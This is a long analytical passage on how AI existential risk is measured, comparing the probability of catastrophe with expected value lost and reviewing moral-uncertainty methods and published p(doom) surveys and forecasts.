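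On a suffering-focused view, a vast future's size counts against it. If one millionth of its resources went to producing severe suffering, that would be 10¹⁶ star systems' worth. A totalist who weighs good and bad equally would value the future only slightly less because of such a small share. MacAskill roughly estimates, after allowing for moral uncertainty, that bad things deserve four to ten times as much weight as good ones, which would not change the totalist's conclusion.

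The scale does not work under a strict suffering-focused view, which gives happiness no value. On that view, no future is better than extinction, so the best feasible future is worth at most zero, and it makes no sense to ask what fraction of that value an outcome has lost.

### A worked case: the interests of people alive now

Bostrom's paper on timing shows what happens when we score AI outcomes only by the interests of existing people. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching raises life expectancy if

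(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

In practice, the choice is often about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk of disaster starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, waiting just over nine years gives people the most expected years of life. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. In both cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, another year of waiting would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than the added safety would save.

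Later versions of the model allow for people who care less about the distant future, for better lives after a successful launch, and for safety research that speeds up once the finished system is available to study. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to shorten the best wait, because many of them are old or ill and may not live to see a later launch.

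Bostrom's p(doom) can also work as an expected loss, since he says in a footnote that it could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A launch certain to kill half of humanity then has the same p(doom) as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone. In the simple model, even a launch certain to kill 97% of people would be worthwhile, because 1,400 years for each of the other 3% averages out at 42 years per person. It would not be worthwhile if, as Bostrom later assumes, each extra year is worth somewhat less to a person than the one before.

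In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and lowering the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. When he counts only people alive now, the best delay is usually a few years at most. He maximises expected value in both papers, and the answers differ mostly because of whose lives he includes.

The main objection is that hardly anyone's values are this narrow. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that the paper leaves out future generations and most of what existing people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue the paper does not discuss.

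*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of future generations for later work. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he added that finding the best timeline overall would require weighing other important factors. Häggström replies that choosing which half of the analysis to publish first is also a decision, and he fears that policymakers will act on the published half. The 97% figure is the break-even point for the life expectancy of people alive today, and it would be an acceptable level of risk only if that were all that mattered.

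### Putting moral theories on one scale

Few people are certain which of these views is right. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes maximising expected choiceworthiness as the most influential proposal for handling this uncertainty. The proposal treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. We score each option on every moral theory we take seriously, weight each score by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results.

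The scores must first be in the same units. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second will get far too much weight. Moral theories don't come with units, so we have to find a way to put their scores on a common scale.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much depends on the method. They divide their confidence equally among three versions of utilitarianism. The first sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be.

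| Theory | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Small, happy utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Good and bad limited | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Only good limited | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Now they compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of the small utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can give the near-best future the same score as the best feasible future, and dystopia the same score as the worst.

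A *fixed reference* gives one gap, such as the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the same size under every theory. The table above uses this method. *Range* matching does the same for the gap between the worst and best feasible futures.

*Pairwise* matching uses something that each pair of theories seems to agree on. Both theories that set no limit on badness add up suffering in the same way, so we can give the worst future a score of −10,000 on both. This multiplies every score on the "no limits" theory by 10,000. The two theories that limit goodness agree about good futures, so their scores stay the same.

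| Method | Average score of the cautious option | Average score of the ambitious option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (extinction to best) | 0.53 | −333 | Cautious |
| Range (worst to best) | 0.14 | 0.17 | Ambitious |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 | Ambitious |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean anything. The forecasts and our confidence in each theory are the same in every row, yet the ranking reverses. Variance matching scales the theories so that their scores are equally spread out over some standard set of outcomes. When MacAskill and Moorhouse try it, the cautious option comes out only slightly ahead.

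All of the methods have problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject those that depend on the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under these methods, anyone who learned this should have cut the unlimited theory's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

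Variance matching avoids that result, but Gustafsson objects to it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. In some cases, a person who follows it makes a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all plausible.

A probability of catastrophe has the same problem if the threshold for catastrophe depends on value. Suppose a catastrophe means losing at least half of the best feasible value. If we average the three theories using the fixed reference, the small utopia is worth 53% of the best future, so it is not a catastrophe. It does count as a catastrophe if we use pairwise matching, because it is then worth less than 0.1% of the best future.

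### What it means for value to be "lost"

Moral realists believe that there are objective facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, the claim that a future lost 40% of its value is true or false, and everyone living in that future could be wrong about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that future people might engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they feel satisfied in tragically mediocre circumstances. A realist would not take their satisfaction as proof that no value had been lost.

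An anti-realist can make nearly the same claim in different words. MacAskill suggests replacing the "correct" moral view with the preferences a person would have after some ideal process of reflection. The loss is then relative to that person, and two people might still disagree after ideal reflection. The same future could be a 40% loss by one person's standards and a 5% loss by the other's, with neither mistaken. To report a single expected loss for a group, an anti-realist must therefore say whose preferences count or how they are combined.

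Some people suspect that much less is at stake if realism is false, which would give realist scales more weight in an average. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes this suspicion as hard to assess. Realism implies that there is a right scale, but we would still have to work out its numbers.

### Objections to taking the average

The most technical objection is that the expected value may not exist. In the Pasadena game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/8 chance of winning 8/3, and so on forever. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. In that order, the sum approaches 0.69, but rearranging the terms can make it approach any number. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value.

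Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the expected value of the real future may be undefined. Suppose life spreads to many clusters of settlements, and the expansion of the universe carries them so far apart that a disaster in one can never reach another. Suppose also that each cluster founds new ones at least as fast as clusters die out. The more clusters there are, the less likely they are all to die out, so enormous totals of life keep a significant probability. Life in them might be good or terrible on average. The possible gains then add up to infinity and so do the possible losses, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

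If there is even a small chance that this model is right, the whole future has no expected value. We could not then use expected value alone to say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing.

Wilkinson replies by extending the theory. One extension ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best, compares the two options at each percentile, and averages the differences. If saving a child makes the outcome slightly better at every percentile, it is the better option. This method fails when the options give humanity different chances of survival, which is the comparison that matters most for AI risk. Wilkinson therefore defends a stronger extension, which cuts off both ends of each ranking and compares the options as the cut portions shrink towards zero.

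This objection applies to a probability of catastrophe only under some definitions of catastrophe. A distribution with no average still has percentiles, so the chance of losing half the value of the 99.99th-percentile future is well defined. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord define a catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the future's *expected* value, and if that expectation is undefined, we have nothing to compare the loss with.

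Another worry is fanaticism, the willingness to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of something vast. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on a moral view with no upper limit, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future can be worth more than a guaranteed small utopia, even if the gamble otherwise ends in extinction. Uncertainty between moral theories can lead to the same problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of someone who thinks the best uses of resources may be ten times as good as ordinary ones, or perhaps a thousand times. A theory on which they are a hundred thousand times as good seems less likely, but hardly a hundred times less likely, and the same reasoning applies to higher ratios, up to ten billion. The most extreme theories then dominate the average, which again may have no finite value.

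One reply is to put an upper limit on value. Another is to separate how good a prospect is from what we should do, so that a person can rate the gamble highly and still have a rule against taking it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* instead treats moral theories rather like citizens whose interests a society has to balance, and proposes ways of combining them that prevent one extreme theory from determining every decision.

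If the line for what counts as a catastrophe is fixed, a scenario with a 0.001% probability can change the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.001 percentage points. But an unlikely scenario can move a line based on expected value. Suppose the future will almost certainly be worth 1 unit, but has a 0.001% chance of being worth 10 million. Its expected value is about 101. An event that removed only the tiny chance would destroy 99% of the expected value, so it would count as an existential catastrophe, even though it would almost certainly not change what happened.

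Risk aversion raises a different problem. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. The standard reply, which goes back to Bernoulli, is to give later years less value. With a moderate adjustment of this kind, which Bostrom takes from health economics, the limit in his simplest model would fall only from about 97% to about 93%. This adjustment will not satisfy people who object to averaging itself.

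Wilkinson points out that strong enough sensitivity to risk would also solve the problem of undefined expectations, because it shrinks the contribution of extreme outcomes. But he thinks an attitude to risk chosen for that purpose would lack independent support and might not match anyone's actual attitude.

Minimising the probability of catastrophe is the same as maximising an average in which every future above the threshold for catastrophe scores 1 and every future below it scores 0. Switching to this measure therefore does not make a person neutral about risk. They would give up any amount of value above the threshold to avoid a slightly higher chance of falling below it, and if they were already below it, they would risk everything for a small chance of getting above it.

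### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the value scale. They trace the study of existential risk to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, the hope that humans will become something greater, and the belief that our effects on the distant future matter most. They argue that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable.

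Few people seem to share that idea. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Like Arepo, Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition can count a fair, sustainable and lasting society as an existential catastrophe. They doubt that most people would put such a society in the same category as nuclear extinction.

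They propose studying how catastrophes happen separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what kind of society is best. They also argue that researchers should state their moral assumptions openly and that the public should have more say through democratic deliberation.

The best reply to the charge that expected loss relies on hidden or unrepresentative values is that its value scale need not be utilitarian. MacAskill and Moorhouse's method works for any view that can rank all prospects consistently, including views on which it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome. Researchers can apply several value scales to the same forecasts and publish all the results, which makes the moral assumptions easier to see. This answers the charge of hidden values better than the charge of unrepresentative ones, because someone still has to choose which scales to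 include.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise binary definitions, including those of Bostrom and Ord. Anyone who reports a probability of existential catastrophe has already judged which futures are nearly worthless, often without stating the value scale they used. A threshold based on extinction or a death toll depends much less on such a judgement, although choosing to track deaths also reflects a moral priority.

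## What published estimates measure

Nearly every published estimate of AI risk is a probability of catastrophe. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the facts, but also because they count different outcomes as catastrophes, use different time horizons and assume different levels of effort at prevention. Almost nobody publishes an estimate of expected value lost, so readers who want one have to decide for themselves how much value each outcome would lose.

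### Three numbers from one forecaster

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for three outcomes. He gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up" its future within those ten years. By powerful AI he meant AI that can make human labour obsolete.

The three events overlap, but his breakdown divides them into pieces that don't:

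| Outcome | Probability | AI takeover | Most people dead within ten years | Future messed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, but most people survive those ten years | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most people die for other reasons | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future messed up in some other way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
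| Total of the "yes" rows | | 22% | 20% | 46% |

The 9% covers causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism. The 15% covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of very fast change. A journalist could fairly quote 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's p(doom). One commenter, who put the chance of a messed-up future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%.

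The 46% comes closest to a probability of existential catastrophe, but Christiano did not say how much value a messed-up future loses. If it loses at least 90% and every other future loses less, the expected value lost could be anywhere from about 41% to about 95%, mostly because the remaining 54% could contain anything from near-best futures to barely tolerable ones. Another commenter pointed out that some futures are neither good nor irreversibly messed up, such as one in which an immortal dictator rules for a thousand years before things turn out well.

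Christiano did connect the two measures for deaths. He explained in a comment that "most" meant more than half of humans, and that the probability of AI killing that many was fairly close to his estimate of the expected fraction of humans killed. The two numbers are close if AI will probably kill either nearly everyone or nearly no one, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, a 20% chance that more than half of humanity dies is compatible with an expected death toll of anywhere from 10% to 60% of humanity.

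That match is weak evidence about the value of the future. Christiano assigned half of his takeover probability to outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years later. He thought they might survive because the AI systems cared about humans a little, but he still expected these outcomes to be pretty bad for people.

Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. His estimates also account for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. He put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but would raise it to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one.

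Overall figures can hide a disagreement about what doom would be like. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so early extinction makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). By Christiano's estimates, most people die within ten years in at most 43% of the messed-up futures. He is much more pessimistic than Buterin overall, but he expects people to survive in a larger share of the bad futures.

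### Personal estimates from 2026

Christiano's more recent statement has no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is closest to the takeover column in the table, but over a much shorter period.

That autumn, other researchers gave figures for extinction. Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. An Anthropic researcher put it at more than 10%, according to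 CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

The highest figure depends on the most conditions. In an interview, Irving gave 50% with no time limit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts this with a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which is for extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone could accept the 70% but also think that a slowdown is as likely as not and that the risk would be 10% if one happened. Their overall estimate would be 40%, which is lower than Irving's.

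An estimate of the probability of extinction gives a minimum for the expected value lost, provided that nothing of value replaces humanity and no future is worse than extinction. Under those assumptions, a 50% chance of extinction means an expected loss of at least 50%.

### Asking directly about value

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried in 2021 to ask about the value of the future itself. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They included people from OpenAI, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would turn out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

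| Cause of the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does too little technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |

Individual answers ran from about 2% to 98%. The sample was small and Bensinger chose the groups, so the averages describe one community at best. A similar survey of that community found a lower median of 10% and mean of 23%, although its organisers had asked about existential catastrophe from AI without restricting the cause, which should have raised the answers. They suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction.

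Public estimates may also be lower than what people actually believe. A commenter who keeps a database of about fifteen earlier estimates was surprised that Bensinger's results were higher than most of them. One suggested explanation was that people give lower numbers in public to avoid looking strange, and another commenter admitted to having done this unintentionally in conversation.

For the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that made a huge effort on safety, for instance by giving ten thousand top researchers the equivalent of 200 years to work on it. He did not want a comparison with the best future imaginable. He gave no benchmark for the second question, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare. Another answered 50% but thought the most plausible narrow reading would lower that to about 15%.

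Bensinger also did not specify the size of the loss. A reader asked whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute, since losing even 0.1% of an astronomically valuable future is an enormous loss in absolute terms. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative change and that no respondent had been confused about this. One respondent, however, had a related confusion about whether the phrase described a destroyed world or a great future that could have been far greater, and had answered 20% as a compromise.

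Bensinger thought that losing 10% of humanity's potential counted as a large relative change. The reader replied that some people would call a future with 90% of its value a win, and that some respondents might have had in mind a loss of at least 30% or 50%. A third participant thought most people would mean a loss of about 90% or more, and quoted Ord's statement that very little potential remains after an existential catastrophe. Bensinger then reread Bostrom and agreed that Bostrom's definition also seemed to require losing most of the value. Bensinger still preferred his own threshold because he more often wanted to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than from a 90% loss.

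Someone with the beliefs in the invented six-future example would answer 70% if "drastically" means a 10% loss and 15% if it means a 90% loss. Bensinger argued that the threshold makes no difference if AI failure almost always destroys 98% or more of the value. But respondents who don't believe that about AI failure need to know what the threshold is. Bensinger said he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

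The reader also proposed asking for the expected fraction of the future's value that would be lost, which would remove the need for a threshold. Another suggestion was to ask for the probability at several thresholds, chosen from 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. Each answer would be a point on a curve, and the area under that curve is the expected loss, though seeing one threshold might influence the answer to the next. In the six-future example, all five answers together would only place the expected loss between 34% and 58%, because the gaps between 10%, 50% and 90% are wide. Adding thresholds of 30% and 70% would narrow the range to between 38% and 51%.

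### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs much larger surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, and the 2022 survey had 738. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Nearly all of its questions matched the earlier ones.

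Everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked two questions about outcomes like extinction. One was about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at every task, would be for humans. Respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build such AI, and they divided 100% probability among five outcomes: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

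The other question had three versions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the version about the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another version added a hundred-year limit. Grace (2025) reports in a methodology FAQ that the medians for extinction-type questions were all 5% except one, which was 10%.

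About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Grace argues that concern about AI probably did not inflate the results much, because the invitation hid the topic and AI Impacts used payments and reminders to recruit people with little interest in it. Few people dropped out after starting, and the medians would have stayed at 5% even if every dropout had been among the least worried.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many questions are written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some require the respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The second objection is fair for the five-outcome question, whose answers are conditional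 on that assumption. Someone who gives 5% to "extremely bad" but sees only a 40% chance that such AI will ever exist is giving a 2% overall probability to an extremely bad outcome from it. The disempowerment question refers only to future AI advances, without that assumption, and its median was also 5%.

Wording affected forecasts of timing much more than forecasts of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date moved by 69 years when the question was about automating all labour rather than high-level machine intelligence. On the risk questions, IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, and that between 41% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave more than a 10% chance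 to extinction or severe disempowerment. The article also misreports the 5% median as a mean.

That slip matters when we compare the two measures. If each respondent counts equally, a group's expected value lost is the average of their individual expected losses. Averaging their probabilities first and then applying the values gives the same result. This doesn't work with medians, which need not even add up to 100% across the five outcomes. A few very worried respondents can triple the mean without moving the median. The 16.2% would therefore be the right figure if each person in the worried minority deserves as much weight as everyone else.

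The choice of respondents matters even more. Here are three groups who answered very similar questions:

| Respondents | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, early 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Adapted from the researchers' question | Between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

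People who attend events about AI risk are likely to be worried already, but this selection is only part of the explanation. AI also advanced a great deal between the first survey and the others, and the Harvard organisers added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded".

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth wave of AI Impacts' survey. According to *How It Could Go*, Globaia's website charting AI scenarios and estimates, AI Impacts ran this wave in December 2024 and published the report in 2026, and the researchers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe had doubled to 10%. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so the doubling is meaningful only if both figures come from the same version. Even if they do, the expected value lost may not have doubled.

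### From five outcomes to one expected value

The five-outcome question comes closer than the others to measuring expected value lost because it covers good futures as well as terrible ones. But the five outcomes have no assigned values, so "on balance good" could mean a future slightly better than today or one with half of all feasible value.

We can compare two invented respondents. The moderate one gives 5% to "extremely bad", the median answer in 2022, and spreads the remaining probability widely across the other outcomes. The polarised one expects AI to go either very well or very badly. We can score their answers on two scales, both with extinction at 0 and an extremely good future at 1. The survival scale suits someone who thinks any decent future achieves most of what matters. The top-heavy scale suits someone who agrees with MacAskill that an ordinary good future would achieve only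 a small fraction of the feasible value.

| Outcome | Moderate respondent | Polarised respondent | Value on the survival scale | Value on the top-heavy scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| On balance good | 35% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 5% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| On balance bad | 10% | 5% | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value lost, survival scale** | 11.75% | 22.5% | | |
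| **Expected value lost, top-heavy scale** | 65.4% | 38.7% | | |

Switching from the survival scale to the top-heavy scale raises the moderate respondent's expected loss from about 12% to 65%, although the forecast stays the same. The polarised respondent gives extremely bad outcomes four times the probability that the moderate one does, and so has the higher expected loss on the survival scale. That respondent has the lower expected loss on the top-heavy scale, because a 60% chance of an extremely good future outweighs everything else.

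Suppose the moderate respondent doubles the probability of "extremely bad" from 5% to 10%. If the extra five points come from "on balance good", the expected loss rises by 4.75 points on the survival scale but by only half a point on the top-heavy one. If they come from "extremely good", the expected loss rises by five points on both scales.

Actual respondents spread their answers widely enough for this to matter. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

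Merging the categories makes any conversion harder. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier expert survey published by Müller and Bostrom in 2016, reported a 31% chance that human-level AI and what follows it would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. If read as a p(doom), that figure is about six times the 5% from AI Impacts, but it includes outcomes that are merely bad. The moderate respondent would answer 15% to the merged question.

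A third design measures severity and likelihood separately. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated both for the AI risks in their own fields, from a list of 24. Each expert then chose the three areas that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it ranked eighth among those concerns but twentieth for severity. The study suggests that the experts may have noticed risks outside their expertise more, or cared about something that the severity scale missed. A five-year horizon leaves out most of the value at stake in a permanent outcome.

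Answers about policy are even harder to convert into a probability of catastrophe or an expected loss. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour a slowdown because they see a 5% chance of losing everything, or because they see a near-certain but modest loss. Another might put the risk at 50% and oppose a slowdown because they expect it to fail.

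### Panels with concrete thresholds

Forecasting researchers usually avoid value judgements by defining events by what an observer could count. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

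The medians for AI by 2100 were:

| Group | At least 10% of humanity dies | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

Raising the threshold from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of nearly everyone reduces the experts' estimate to a quarter of its size and the superforecasters' to less than a fifth. If we treat each row as one person's beliefs, we can estimate an expected death toll. The experts' expected toll would be 3.9% of humanity if every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly 10% of people, and nearly 12% if each killed almost everyone. Disasters that killed fewer than 10% would add to both figures.

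An estimate with a deadline can also be converted into a yearly risk and compared with other hazards. Globaia converts the extinction figures into a constant yearly risk over 75 years, about 1 in 20,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,500 for the experts. It compares these with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the failure of an existing dam, but notes that a dam failure is a local disaster, so even equal probabilities would leave a vast difference in severity. The constant rate is also artificial, because the risk from AI may be concentrated in the few years around the arrival of very capable systems. The 10% from the AI Impacts survey cannot be converted because it has no date.

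Neither of the tournament's thresholds covers a future in which people survive but live badly. In a later project, the institute questioned AI sceptics and people worried about AI on other outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a fall in the typical person's rating of their own life to below 4 out of 10. The two groups still disagreed widely, which suggests that their dispute was about more than how hard it would be to kill everyone.

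The institute has since set up a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the panel's 2025 results, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast measures the size of AI's effects, which an expert could expect to be mostly good or mostly terrible, so it gives neither a probability of catastrophe nor an expected loss.

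### Which answers events can test

Forecasts with a date and a countable outcome are the easiest to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how a group consisting largely of junior AI professionals predicted AI systems' performance on five benchmarks related to AI research. Their median forecasts were mostly accurate. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is evidence that they understand the pace of AI progress, which affects the risk. It provides little evidence about whether very capable systems will be misaligned, and none about how much value would be lost if they were.

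Extinction forecasts have a date and a clear outcome, but events can test them only weakly. Nobody could score them after an extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a superforecaster who gave extinction 0.38% will have given survival 99.62%, and an expert who gave extinction 3% will have given survival 97%, so the result would favour the superforecaster by only 1.03 to 1. It would favour the superforecaster by about 2 to 1 over someone who gave extinction 50% for the same period, but Irving's 50% has no deadline. Williams's 70% has one, but to score it people would first have to agree on whether there had been regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

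If a disaster killed 10% of humanity, survivors could check the forecast, although they might still dispute whether AI caused it. Christiano's 46% is much harder to check after ten years, because a bad regime might still fall later. Answers to Bensinger's questions may never be testable, because even a complete history of the future would not show how things would have gone with far more safety research, or settle how much better that outcome would have been.

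Asking only questions that can be settled by observing events would leave out much of what concerns many people. In Christiano's breakdown, 26 of the 46 percentage points come from futures in which most people survive the first ten years. In the six-future example, suppose the takeover kills everyone, the disaster followed by recovery kills 10% of people, and the other futures involve no mass deaths. The probability of catastrophe is then 20% by the tournament's definition. Half of that comes from the disaster followed by recovery, which lowers expected value by only 0.5 points. The definition excludes the oppressive regime, the mediocre lock-in and the split future, which together account for 76% of the expected value lost.

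Asking people to rate their lives would probably reveal the oppressive regime, but it might not reveal the mediocre lock-in, because its inhabitants could be perfectly satisfied.

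## When the two measures rank actions alike

Someone deciding what to do about AI can sometimes find the best option without a good estimate of either measure. If the option that most reduces the probability of catastrophe also most reduces the expected value lost, it makes sense to use whichever measure is easier to estimate.

Bostrom's Maxipok rule relies on the two measures ranking actions alike. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", hence the name, where an OK outcome is one without existential catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom described the conditions under which the rule would become less useful.

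He was replying to Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, who agreed that our effects on the far future matter most. Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with speeding up progress and found reducing risk far more valuable, but Beckstead pointed out that some actions do neither. Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up progress, since someone else would soon have invented one. But the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and once it existed it was hard to change. Beckstead calls such lasting shifts trajectory changes. His term also covers preventing an existential catastrophe, but we use it only for changes that don't work through the chance of one.

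Extinction is a bigger problem than a social norm that makes the future one millionth worse. But Beckstead argued that the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where to put effort, since small improvements might be much easier to make.

In reply, Bostrom warned that anyone who keeps weakening a principle to make it more probably correct will arrive at "maximize expected good", which is too general to guide anyone. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many equally plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are, the concept is less useful and we need "a more complicated calculation". He accepted that global values and coordination might vary in this way, and that the value of the future might vary with them.

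### Two ways for an action to help

MacAskill and Assadi set out such a calculation in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare each action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which you waste the time or money you could have spent on *x*. P_x is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if you take action *x*, and K_x is the expected value of the future if you take *x* and no catastrophe occurs. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline.

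If we set the value of a catastrophe at zero, the expected value of the future is P_x K_x with the action and P_b K_b without it. The gain from acting is the difference. Adding and subtracting P_x K_b splits it in two:

P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

The first term on the right is the action's *existential impact*, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what a surviving future would have been worth without the action. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which is the change in how good the surviving futures are multiplied by the chance of reaching one. On a scale where the benchmark future is worth 1, the total gain equals the fall in expected value lost.

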